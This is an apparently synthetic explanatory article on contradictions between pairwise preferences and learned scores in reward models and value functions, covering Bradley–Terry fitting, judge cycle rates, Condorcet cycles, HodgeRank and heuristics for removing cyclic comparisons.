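# Enforcing preference consistency in learned value functions with ordering constraints

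## What learned values are and where their contradictions come from

A value function is a learned function that scores a state, an action or an answer by how good it is or how much reward to expect from it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and feedback, relies on these scores to choose between actions. A person or a model can also compare two of these options and label one as better or the two as tied. These comparisons often contradict the scores and can contradict each other. Enforcing preference consistency means changing the scores until they follow an order that the comparisons support.

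Developers of large language models use a kind of value function called a reward model, which scores outputs to provide the training signal for another model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train the reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and then tune the language model towards responses that score high. The labels come from human annotators or from a judge, a model that supplies comparisons or scores in place of a person.

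A reward model might score four answers to the question "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" as follows.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A safe number of days, with the reason | 1.2 |
| B | The same number of days, without a reason | 1.8 |
| C | Advice to smell the rice first | 0.5 |
| D | Two weeks | −0.4 |

Suppose also that annotators put A over B, B over C and C over D.

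### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a paper of 1952. It sets the chance that A beats B to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. Equal scores give a probability of one half. B scores 1.3 higher than C, so the model gives B a 0.79 probability of being preferred to C. A scores 0.6 lower than B, so its probability of being preferred to B is 0.35, although the annotators chose A.

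Training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all comparisons. With the scores above, the loss is 0.24 for B over C and 1.04 for A over B. Each comparison pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome, which is 0.21 for B over C and 0.65 for A over B. In this example, the comparison that the scores get wrong therefore pushes about three times as hard as the one they already get right. Annotators sometimes also grade their judgments ("slightly better", "significantly better"), but the plain loss ignores these grades. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that the usual fixes depend on margins or weights that someone sets by hand.

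The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that, for any three answers A, B and C, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the model from the statistician I. J. Good's rule that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and B beats C 80% of the time (4 to 1), then A must beat C with odds of 28 to 3, or about 90%. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives a formula for this third probability. Real comparison data frequently violate the transitivity that the model assumes, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

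Suppose annotators pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three frequencies. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact scores exist only if the log odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero, and here they sum to 0.85 + 1.39 − 0.41, or 1.83. The same paper notes that practitioners fit the model whether or not this condition holds. The order is still consistent, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so a model can get the order right even though it can't match the probabilities. Ordering constraints deal only with the order, by requiring one option's value to be at least another's, sometimes by a set margin.

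### Why a list of numbers cannot contradict itself

A partial order is a ranking without contradictions in which some pairs may stay unranked. In *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013) require that someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A function is consistent with the partial order if the preferred option always gets the higher number and tied options get equal numbers. Many functions can be consistent with the same partial order. For example, if the annotators had judged only A over B and C over D, they could score A, B, C and D as 4, 3, 2, 1 or as 3, 1, 4, 2. Both sets of scores would be consistent, but A is the best answer in the first and C is the best in the second.

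A preference graph represents the comparisons with one node per answer and an arrow from the preferred answer to the other in each pair. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, build one for each group of candidate answers by asking a judge about every pair, or six questions for four candidates. A tie leaves no arrow. The rice example gives the path A → B → C → D. Adding a preference for C over A would create a cycle, which is a path of arrows that leads back to its start.

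Numerical scores cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, which contradicts the preference for C over A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, where every pair has a majority winner, scores that agree with all the majorities exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the answers can be ranked from best to worst and given scores in that order. The proof does not rely on the logistic function, so a different formula linking scores to preferences would not avoid the problem, and neither would a larger network.

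The contradiction can therefore be among the comparisons, between the comparisons and the scores, or among the successive updates a learning algorithm makes to reach its scores, but never within the list of scores itself.

### Comparisons that contradict each other

Suppose the training data contain three comparisons: A preferred over B, B over C, and C over A. The three score differences around the loop add up to zero, so increasing one decreases at least one other. The total loss is smallest, at 2.08, when all three answers have the same score. The fitted model then gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so it learns no order among the three. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would satisfy two of the three comparisons, but the total loss would be 2.75.

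Some such cycles come from noise in the judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues, in *Voting with the Graph*, find cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by current judges and attribute them mainly to random error. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) distinguishes incoherence across a set of answers from a simpler fault on a single pair, where the verdict changes when the two answers swap places in the prompt. The simpler fault goes undetected if the judge sees each pair only once. Ties can also produce contradictions, as when a judge ties A with B and B with C but still prefers A to C. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, trace most of the transitivity failures in their tests to such ties.

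A cycle can also arise when no annotator makes a mistake. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One third of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C; another third rank them B, C, A; the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained on the pooled labels is therefore trained on the same cycle that a noisy judge would have produced.

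### Scores that reverse comparisons

In the rice example, the annotators' comparisons form a chain with no contradictions, and the scores form a consistent ranking, as any scores do. The two still conflict, because annotators preferred A to B but the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 1.8. A pair that the model scores in the opposite order to the annotators' preference is a reversal.

Scores and comparisons often conflict even when they come from the same model. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, and the two methods disagreed on 23.32% of pairs. They attribute this to the coarse scale, on which answers of different quality get the same score. Their test set was balanced across score levels, so the rate may differ on ordinary data.

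Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, found the problem while training reward models for robots. They had a larger model score videos of robot tasks and answers to questions about the videos, and also compare the same items in pairs. In the resulting training data, 20.15% of pairs were reversals, meaning that the item that won the comparison had a strictly lower score. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from *TrustJudge*, which also counts a conflict when two answers have equal scores but the comparison picks a winner. The difference matters for isotonic projection, a standard way of repairing scores, because it removes reversals by creating ties.

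### Value updates that conflict

Outside language models, a value function usually estimates the total future reward from a state, such as a position in a game. After every step, temporal-difference learning moves the state's value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The next state's value is also a learned estimate, and textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) call this use of one estimate to update another bootstrapping. If a state has value 2.0, the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state has value 3.0, the target is 2.7 and the state's value rises towards it.

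The method converges to the correct values under suitable conditions when each state has its own table entry, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. But a neural network has far fewer weights than there are states, so an update at one state shifts the values of many others. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) points out that making one estimate more accurate makes others less accurate. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measure this effect by the inner product of two updates' gradients, which is positive when the updates help each other and negative when they work against each other.

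Learned values can also conflict because of limits in the function that stores them, not just because of noise. *ConQUR* (2020) recounts a small example of this problem, which researchers call delusional bias. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that assumes the best action at the next state, updates one state as if the agent will take a certain action at the next. But the function cannot rank that action first at both states, so the updates assume a combination of choices that no policy (a rule for picking actions) available to the learner can make. The best policy the function can represent in this example is worth 0.5, but Q-learning settles on one worth 0.3.

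*Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fang and Lan, 2026) treats learning a value function as learning a partial order. It turns temporal-difference updates into suggestions that one state's value should be at least as high as another's. These suggestions can conflict by forming a loop, for example if state X should exceed Y by at least 0.2, Y should exceed Z by at least 0.2, and Z should exceed X by at least 0.2. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.6, which is impossible. An algorithm that enforces them one at a time raises X, then Z, then Y, then X again, and never settles.

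Some unstable updates are of a different kind. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) discusses two states whose estimated values are θ and 2θ, where θ is a shared parameter. Suppose the first state leads to the second, all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and only the first state is updated. If θ starts at 1, the first state's target is 1.8. A step halfway to the target raises θ to 1.4, but also raises the target to 2.52. The gap between them has grown from 0.8 to 1.12, and it keeps growing with further updates, though both true values are zero. The second state ranks above the first throughout, so a constraint that preserves this order would not stop the divergence.

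### The case for enforcing an order

The main reason to let comparisons correct scores is that comparisons are often better evidence. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang and colleagues checked reward models against human ratings on 1,000 test items, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. Their own model reached 0.55 when it compared items and 0.42 when it scored them, and every model they tried did better with comparisons. They also prove that when the order is correct, the smallest change that makes the scores follow it never moves them further from the true scores overall, and moves them closer if they had violated the order. The guarantee does not hold when the order is wrong.

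Leaving the conflict in place also interferes with training. When a model trains on both kinds of label for the rice answers, B's score pushes it to rank B above A and the comparison pushes it to rank B below A, so each label partly undoes the other's effect.

Transitivity lets one correct comparison settle others. Suppose we know B over C and C over D. Judging A over B then also places A above C and D, without anyone comparing those pairs. If ten answers form a chain, nine comparisons settle all 45 pairs. Zhang and colleagues derive a related result for value functions. Given the true order, the amount of data needed grows with the size of the largest group of states that the order leaves unranked against each other, rather than with the total number of states. Transitivity also spreads mistakes. If the only judgment on D wrongly put it over A, D would also rank above B and C, and the advice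 to keep rice for two weeks would come first.

Consistency also doesn't protect against a bias that all the comparisons share. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* observes that a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits Bradley–Terry scores exactly, yet can still rank pairs in the opposite order from the one people would choose on reflection. Such a preference creates no cycles, so checking for them won't reveal it.

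Before imposing an order on learned values, a designer must decide whether a given contradiction is an error. The designer then chooses which comparisons to keep as constraints so that no cycle remains, how to adjust the estimates, and how strictly to enforce the order. The last step is to test whether the right order is enough for a good policy and whether the system actually behaves better.

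## Deciding whether a contradiction is an error

A cycle means that no scores can satisfy every comparison, but it can arise without anyone making a mistake. If a judge misjudged one pair, dropping that comparison should make the scores more accurate. If the cycle comes from disagreement between annotators, there is no true order to recover, and any ranking of those answers comes from the designer's procedure rather than from the annotators.

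### How often judges contradict themselves

The Cycle Incidence Rate is the percentage of answer groups whose comparisons contain at least one cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the Conflict Detection Rate in *Taming the Judge*, the first version of *Voting with the Graph*. They used RewardBench 2, a test set with one answer that people preferred and three that they rejected for each prompt. A judge compares all six pairs in each group of four. The calculation needs no human labels, so a developer can run it on any set of prompts.

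The two versions of the paper give different rates because they cover different judges. The first version reports a maximum of 6.7% and an average of 4.9% for a set that includes GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The 5–9% range mentioned earlier comes from the revised version, which covers newer judges whose rates range from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A judge that flips a coin for every pair and never declares a tie provides a baseline for these rates. The six comparisons among four answers have 64 possible outcomes, and only 24 of them match a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, so the baseline rate is 62.5%.

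| Answers in group | Possible outcomes | Outcomes without a cycle | Cyclic by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% |

The baseline rises quickly with group size, so a rate for groups of three is not comparable with a rate for groups of four.

Ties also lower the cycle rate without making the judge any better. A tie adds no arrow, so a judge that tied every pair would have a rate of 0%. When Liu and colleagues tested four prompts, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was the least accurate, picking the preferred answer in 76.8% of comparisons, and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) was the most accurate, at 85.7%. They attribute this pattern to cautious prompts producing more ties, which leaves fewer arrows to form cycles.

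Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted cycles among groups of three answers, each from a different language model. GPT-4-Turbo, an older judge, produced cycles on 3.98% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.45% when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21–23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

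### How much of the preference is cyclic

Counting cycles ignores the strength of each preference. If A always beats B and B always beats C, then C beating A 51% of the time counts the same as C beating A every time. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method that takes strength into account. It finds the scores whose differences are the best least-squares fit to the measured strengths, and treats the remainder as cyclic.

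Suppose annotators prefer A to B by 1, B to C by 1, and A to C by 0.5. The method chooses scores that minimise

(s_A − s_B − 1)² + (s_B − s_C − 1)² + (s_A − s_C − 0.5)²

The solution is 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C.

| Pair | Measured strength | Fitted gap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The measured strengths around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero. The method spreads this excess evenly over the three steps, which leaves a remainder of 0.5 on each. The squared remainders total 0.75 and the squared strengths total 2.25, so scores leave a third of the squared strength unexplained.

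The comparisons are consistent about the order and conflict only on the size of A's lead over C, as in the earlier example with 70%, 80% and 60%. If C instead beat A by 0.1, the comparisons would form a cycle. HodgeRank would still rank the answers A, B, C, with scores of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, but those scores would leave 73% of the squared strength unexplained. If C beat A by 1, all three scores would be zero and the whole preference would be cyclic.

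Jiang and colleagues split the remainder into a local part, which comes from groups of three in which annotators compared every pair, and a global part, which comes from longer loops. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, any contradiction around that loop is global. When a judge compares every pair, the global part is zero because every longer loop can be divided into loops of three.

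A large local part with a small global part suggests that the ranking is reliable for options ranked far apart but not for those ranked close together. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. GPT-4-Turbo's higher cycle rate among similar models fits this pattern.

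HodgeRank's remainder doesn't identify the cause, though. A careless judge and a real disagreement can leave the same amount unexplained.

### The case that cycles are random error

To support their view that most cycles are random error, Liu and colleagues present a noise model in an appendix. It assumes that the answers have a true ranking and that each comparison independently follows it with a probability p above one half.

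Suppose the true order of four answers, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets only one pair wrong, by ranking D above A. With arrows pointing from the preferred answer to the other, this creates two cycles of three answers, D → A → B → D and D → A → C → D. The false arrow, D → A, is in both cycles, while each correct arrow is in at most one, so D → A is the likely error.

More generally, a false arrow between answers d places apart lies in about (d − 1)p² such cycles through the answers between them. A correct arrow in a group of n answers lies in at most about (n − 2)p(1 − p). With four answers and p = 0.8, a false arrow from D to A lies in an average of 1.28 such cycles, and a correct arrow in at most 0.32.

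The argument fails for neighbours in the ranking. Putting B over A by mistake produces another valid ranking, B, A, C, D. Of the six single mistakes a judge could make on this group, three involve neighbours and create no cycle. According to the appendix, false arrows lie in more cycles at any distance, but its formula gives zero for neighbours (d = 1).

Liu and colleagues also simulated judges with error rates of 10–30% on groups of 8 to 12 answers. On average, 85.2% of the arrows their method flagged were errors, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. But the simulation generated its errors independently, so it can't show whether real judges' errors are independent.

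Their published figures allow a rough test of that assumption. With the most accurate prompt, Qwen3-32B failed to pick the preferred answer in 14.3% of comparisons. If it made independent errors at that rate on all six pairs in a group, about 34% of groups would contain a cycle, but the measured figure is 6.7%. Even if the judge ranked the three rejected answers without contradiction and erred only on pairs that include the preferred answer, independent errors would produce cycles in about 25% of groups. An independent error rate of 2.3% on all six pairs would produce the measured 6.7%.

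Ties may explain part of the gap, since a tie counts against accuracy but creates no arrow. The rest must come from errors that tend to agree with one another, as they would if the judge had a fixed bias. Liu and colleagues define p to cover random error but not systematic bias, so this doesn't refute the noise model, though it does suggest that random error accounts for a small share of this judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real error rates vary with question difficulty, and that some preferences may be cyclic without any error.

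Averaging gives better evidence that the contradictions are noise. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models by combining GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among the models, although the same judge had produced cycles on individual prompts. Averaging would not have removed contradictions that pointed the same way on every prompt.

### Errors that leave no cycle

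A judge can be wrong most of the time without contradicting itself. Suppose a judge compares every pair of four answers about cooked rice and always picks the longer one, which ranks them D, A, C, B. Only two of its six verdicts agree with the annotators' order of A, B, C, D, and its top answer, D, advises keeping rice for two weeks. A judge that flipped a coin would get three of the six right on average, even though its verdicts would usually contain a cycle.

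Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this among real judges. In the first version of their paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest cycle rate but poor accuracy, while Qwen3-32B had the highest cycle rate and strong accuracy. A low cycle rate therefore can't replace checking against human judgments.

Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, can produce either a cycle or a false order. If a judge always picks the answer listed first, its verdicts contain no information about the answers. They form a cycle if the developer presents the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, but produce the ranking A, B, C if the last pair appears as A–C instead.

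*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) tested this bias by asking five models to compare the options of multiple-choice questions in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 33% of pairs for GPT-4o and on 17% for Qwen-1.5-110B, the most stable of the five. All five appeared much more consistent when checked for contradictions within a single layout, but a judge that always picked the first option would have passed that check perfectly.

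They also asked the models to rank four options from best to worst and then from worst to best. GPT-4o's two rankings agreed on 44.6% of questions, and the other models' on 28–34%. Each ranking is free of cycles, so only comparing the two reveals a contradiction. These models date from 2024, but the tests work on any judge.

### Cycles that no one caused by mistake

Some cycles come from combining the preferences of people who are each consistent, as in the Condorcet paradox. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that even with three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This is a theorem about a probability model, and doesn't show how often such cycles appear in real annotation data.

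A single judge can reach the same result by weighing several criteria. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts weights factual accuracy at 30%, format at 25%, clarity at 20%, engagement at 15% and handling ambiguity at 10%. Suppose three answers rank as follows.

| Criteria | Total weight | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | A, B, C |
| Format and ambiguity | 35% | B, C, A |
| Clarity and engagement | 35% | C, A, B |

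If the judge prefers whichever answer wins on the criteria with more total weight, A beats B with 65% of the weight, B beats C with 65%, and C beats A with 70%. These preferences form a cycle even though the judge followed its rule exactly. A judge that scored each answer on every criterion and added up the weighted scores could never produce a cycle, so whether this one is an error depends on which rule the developer intended.

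People may behave similarly. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered participants a series of gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Some participants chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles, since the chances looked almost the same. The same participants chose the better chance of winning between the first and last gambles. Their choices formed a regular cycle, which random slips would not explain.

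Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed this reading in 2011. They argued that someone whose ranking is consistent at any given moment, but changes over time, can also produce cyclic majorities across repeated choices. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that such changing rankings could explain many of the results.

This explanation is easy to test. Any ranking of three options satisfies at most two of the comparisons A over B, B over C and C over A, so in any mixture of rankings the percentages for the three comparisons add up to at most 200%. Three two-thirds majorities add up to exactly 200%, so consistent people who disagree, or one person whose moods change, could have produced them. Three majorities of 80% add up to 240%, so at least some judgments must come from something other than a consistent ranking. The test works for a group of annotators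 or for repeated verdicts from one judge, if there are enough verdicts to measure the percentages well.

Developers often can't tell which kind of cycle a model judge has produced. *ELSPR* (2025) treats non-transitive judgments as faults to remove from training data, and notes that six prompt templates in earlier work brought only limited improvement. Xu and colleagues found cycles even at temperature 0, which removes almost all deliberate randomness from a model's output. Cycles also remained when they averaged verdicts over both orders of each pair, and they conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one.

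Asking a judge to repeat a comparison can remove random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right about 94% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer would give the same verdict all five times. A cycle that persists when the comparisons are repeated and the answers swap positions is probably systematic, but it could still come from a bias rather than a preference worth keeping.

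### What a reward model learns from a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model gives equal scores to all three answers in a symmetric cycle, as the earlier example showed. Deleting one arrow, as Liu and colleagues do, instead produces a ranking that depends on which arrow is deleted. Deleting C over A ranks the answers A, B, C. Deleting A over B gives B, C, A, and deleting B over C gives C, A, B. Nothing in the data favors one of these rankings over the others, so the result is arbitrary.

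*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) avoids this by treating two answers as tied if each can be reached from the other by following arrows. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, they are tied above D. The method keeps the comparisons that the cycle doesn't affect, but one mistake can erase much of the ranking. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, a false arrow from D to A puts all four answers in a cycle, and the method ties them all.

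A reward model can still find the best answer when the other answers form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one annotator compares each pair, Bradley–Terry training gives the highest score to an answer that beats every other. For example, if A beats B, C and D, it comes first even if B, C and D form a cycle. If the comparisons contain no cycle, training recovers the whole ranking. The proof works because every pair has exactly one winner, so the scores rank answers by their number of wins.

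The guarantee fails when several annotators compare each pair. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But standard training orders the answers by their share of wins summed across pairs, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B. The reward model therefore puts B first, although the majority preferences contain no cycle. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the percentages for each pair with its majority winner before training. A then has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the model recovers the majority's order.

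With a single annotator per pair, the theorem applies to the winner in the collected labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a developer draws a different annotator at random for each pair in this example. A beats both other answers in 36% of cases and B beats both in 40%. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The cycle arises because the annotators have different rankings, not because anyone made a mistake, and the population's majorities still form a consistent order. Collecting more labels for each pair would reveal that order, but Xiao and colleagues note that this takes many more labels than developers usually collect.

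### Methods that keep cyclic preferences

Some methods represent cycles instead of removing them. A general preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability that one beats the other, without first giving each a score. One way to build such a model is to give each answer several numbers. Two are enough to represent a cycle, which a single score cannot do. For example, the two numbers can be coordinates that space A, B and C equally around a circle. If each answer beats the next with a strength equal to the sine of the angle between them, each strength is 0.87, which the logistic function converts to a 70% chance of winning.

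Nash learning from human feedback uses a preference model to train a language model in a game where two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to produce the preferred answer. The solution is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. If three answers form a symmetric cycle, that policy gives each one a third of the time. When one answer beats all others, Nash learning can select it, according to a result that Xiao and colleagues cite.

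When the cycle is uneven, the Nash policy can favour a different response from the one Bradley–Terry training ranks first. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry training would put A first, because A has the highest total share of wins. The Nash policy gives A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time. It favours C because a policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C.

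The policy can also be very sensitive to noise. If C beats A 49% of the time, A beats both other answers and the policy always gives A. If C beats A 51% of the time, the comparisons form a cycle and the policy gives A only about 20% of the time. Practical versions soften this jump by penalising changes from the original language model, but a preference model that can represent real cycles can still learn false ones from noise in the data.

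The amount of computation can rise too. A reward model needs 16 evaluations to score 16 answers, while a model that reads two answers at a time needs 120 to compare every pair, or 240 to compare them in both orders. A model that gives each answer its own set of numbers needs only 16, but training must still find a policy that no other policy beats, which is harder than maximising a fixed reward.

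Xiao and colleagues describe another target, which preserves the disagreement between groups of annotators. It divides annotators into groups with consistent preferences and mixes the groups' preferred answers in proportion to each group's size. In the 60–40 example, their suggested approximation would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Standard reward modelling does not generally reach this target, and estimating it requires knowing how often annotators rank each answer first.

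When comparisons form a cycle, a developer who needs a single score for each answer must either give every answer in the cycle the same score or discard at least one of the comparisons.

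## Turning comparisons into constraints without cycles

Ordering constraints need a preference graph without cycles, but raw comparisons can contain them. The designer has to choose which comparisons become arrows in the graph, weight them by confidence, decide what a tie means, and then remove arrows until no cycle is left. If some of the cycles reflect real preferences rather than errors, removing arrows discards true information.

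### Choosing and weighting the arrows

The simplest filter is a threshold. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) trains several models to rank the same options and defines the support for A over B as the fraction of models that rank A higher. It keeps the arrow only if the support exceeds a threshold of at least one half, and leaves a pair unordered if its support is too close to one half.

A threshold doesn't prevent cycles by itself. In the Condorcet example, A over B, B over C and C over A each have two-thirds support, so a threshold of 0.6 keeps all three arrows. A high enough threshold rules out cycles if the votes come from consistent rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most three of the four arrows in a loop of four, so the average support around the loop is at most 75%, and a threshold of 0.75 removes at least one arrow. With ten options the safe threshold is 0.9, which may leave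 few arrows. A judge that compares each pair separately has no such safe threshold, because its verdicts may not fit any ranking.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead lets the designer set the coverage, the minimum fraction of pairs that must get a verdict. The method then abstains on the pairs with the highest risk of error. Suppose the risks on six pairs are 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 45%. Keeping all six gives an average error of 21%, and keeping the best four gives 11%. This works only if the risk estimates are right, and a judge that always prefers longer answers may seem very reliable on pairs it gets wrong.

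*A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) criticizes an earlier threshold method for needing the support for every pair in advance, and instead fits a probability model with a margin. If such a model gives each option one score and draws an arrow from one option to another only when the first scores higher by more than the margin, the arrows can't form a cycle, because the score differences around any loop sum to zero.

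Each arrow's weight shows how much evidence supports it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, add up the verdicts of several judges, so an arrow's weight increases with each judge that agrees. They work with groups of ten answers, where cycles are common. Even GPT-4o produced at least one cycle in 64% of groups on a set of programming problems.

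They also prove that if the judges err independently, and each is wrong less than half the time, the chance of missing the true order falls exponentially as the number of judges grows. The bound is loose. For four answers with a complete true order and judges that are wrong 30% of the time, it takes about 275 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the order. Their main experiments combine three judges. With a 30% error rate and independent errors, a majority of three would be right on 78% of pairs. If the judges share a bias, adding more of them only increases the weight of the wrong arrows.

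### What a tie means

*Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty* (2017) distinguishes indifference, where two options are equally good, from incomparability, where there is no ranking between them. A judge's answer of "tie" could indicate either. The two values should be equal in the first case and have no constraint between them in the second.

Liu et al. and Hu et al. both leave ties out of the graph. In Liu et al.'s tests, ties made up about 8% of comparisons. Leaving them out is safe but loses information, because if the judge called A and B equal, A could still score 5 and B −5 without violating any constraint.

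Tied options cannot all have equal values in the case mentioned earlier, where a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. A compromise is to require the values of tied options to differ by at most, say, 0.2. Values of 0.3, 0.15 and 0 for A, B and C then satisfy all three judgments.

### Why removing the fewest arrows is hard

Checking whether a graph has a cycle is easy. Liu and colleagues use an algorithm by Robert Tarjan that identifies every set of options connected in a loop, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Choosing which arrows to delete is much harder. The usual goal is to delete as few arrows, or as little total weight, as possible, and this problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of options, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

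In *Learning to Order Things*, Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999) consider a function that gives each pair of options a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly one should rank above the other. They prove that deciding whether some full ranking reaches a given level of agreement with this function is NP-complete, even when the function is a weighted average of rankings with three levels each.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given a list of triples (a, b, c), the task is to find a single ranking in which every triple appears in the order a, b, c or one of its rotations, b, c, a and c, a, b. The proof turns each triple into three comparisons, a over b, b over c and c over a. These form a cycle, so no ranking satisfies all three. The permitted rotations satisfy two of them, and every other order satisfies only one. A ranking that agrees with two comparisons in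 every triple therefore solves the original problem. Each cycle is easy to break alone, but the triples share options, so breaking one cycle restricts how the others can be broken.

This hardness matters less for small groups. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can count the violated arrows in all of them within about a second. Liu and colleagues estimate that a judge needs one to ten seconds to compare a typical group, so an exact search would be practical in their setting. Sixteen answers have about 21 trillion orders, but an algorithm can build the best order for each set of answers from the best orders of smaller sets, and there are only 65,536 sets. Shortcuts become necessary with dozens or hundreds of options, as when a reinforcement learner compares all the states in a training batch.

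### Sources first, sinks last

Liu and colleagues use a shortcut that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds a full order and then deletes every arrow that points backwards in it. It repeats these steps until no options remain:

1. Move any source, an option that loses no comparison, to the front.
2. Move any sink, an option that wins no comparison, to the back.
3. If there are no sources or sinks, take the option with the most wins minus losses and put it next in line at the front.

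Suppose a judge compares the four answers about cooked rice and gets five pairs right: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and C over D. It gets the sixth wrong by putting D, the advice to keep rice for two weeks, over A. Every answer now has at least one win and one loss, so there are no sources or sinks. A and B both have two wins and one loss, and the rule doesn't determine which to take.

If the algorithm takes A first, B becomes a source, and then C does. The resulting order is A, B, C, D, and the only backward arrow is the mistaken one. If it takes B first, the remaining answers form the cycle A → C → D → A, with one win and one loss each, so the algorithm has to break another tie. The table shows every outcome. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain, which is how Liu and colleagues compute rewards before rescaling.

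| Choices | Final order | Deleted arrows | Rewards for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | D → A | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| B, then A | B, A, C, D | A → B, D → A | 1, 2, −1, −2 |
| B, then C | B, C, D, A | A → B, A → C | −1, 2, 0, −1 |
| B, then D | B, D, A, C | A → B, C → D | 0, 2, −2, 0 |

Taking B first always deletes two arrows and puts B above A. In the last two rows, the algorithm keeps the judge's mistake and deletes two correct comparisons. The best answer then gets the same reward as the dangerous one.

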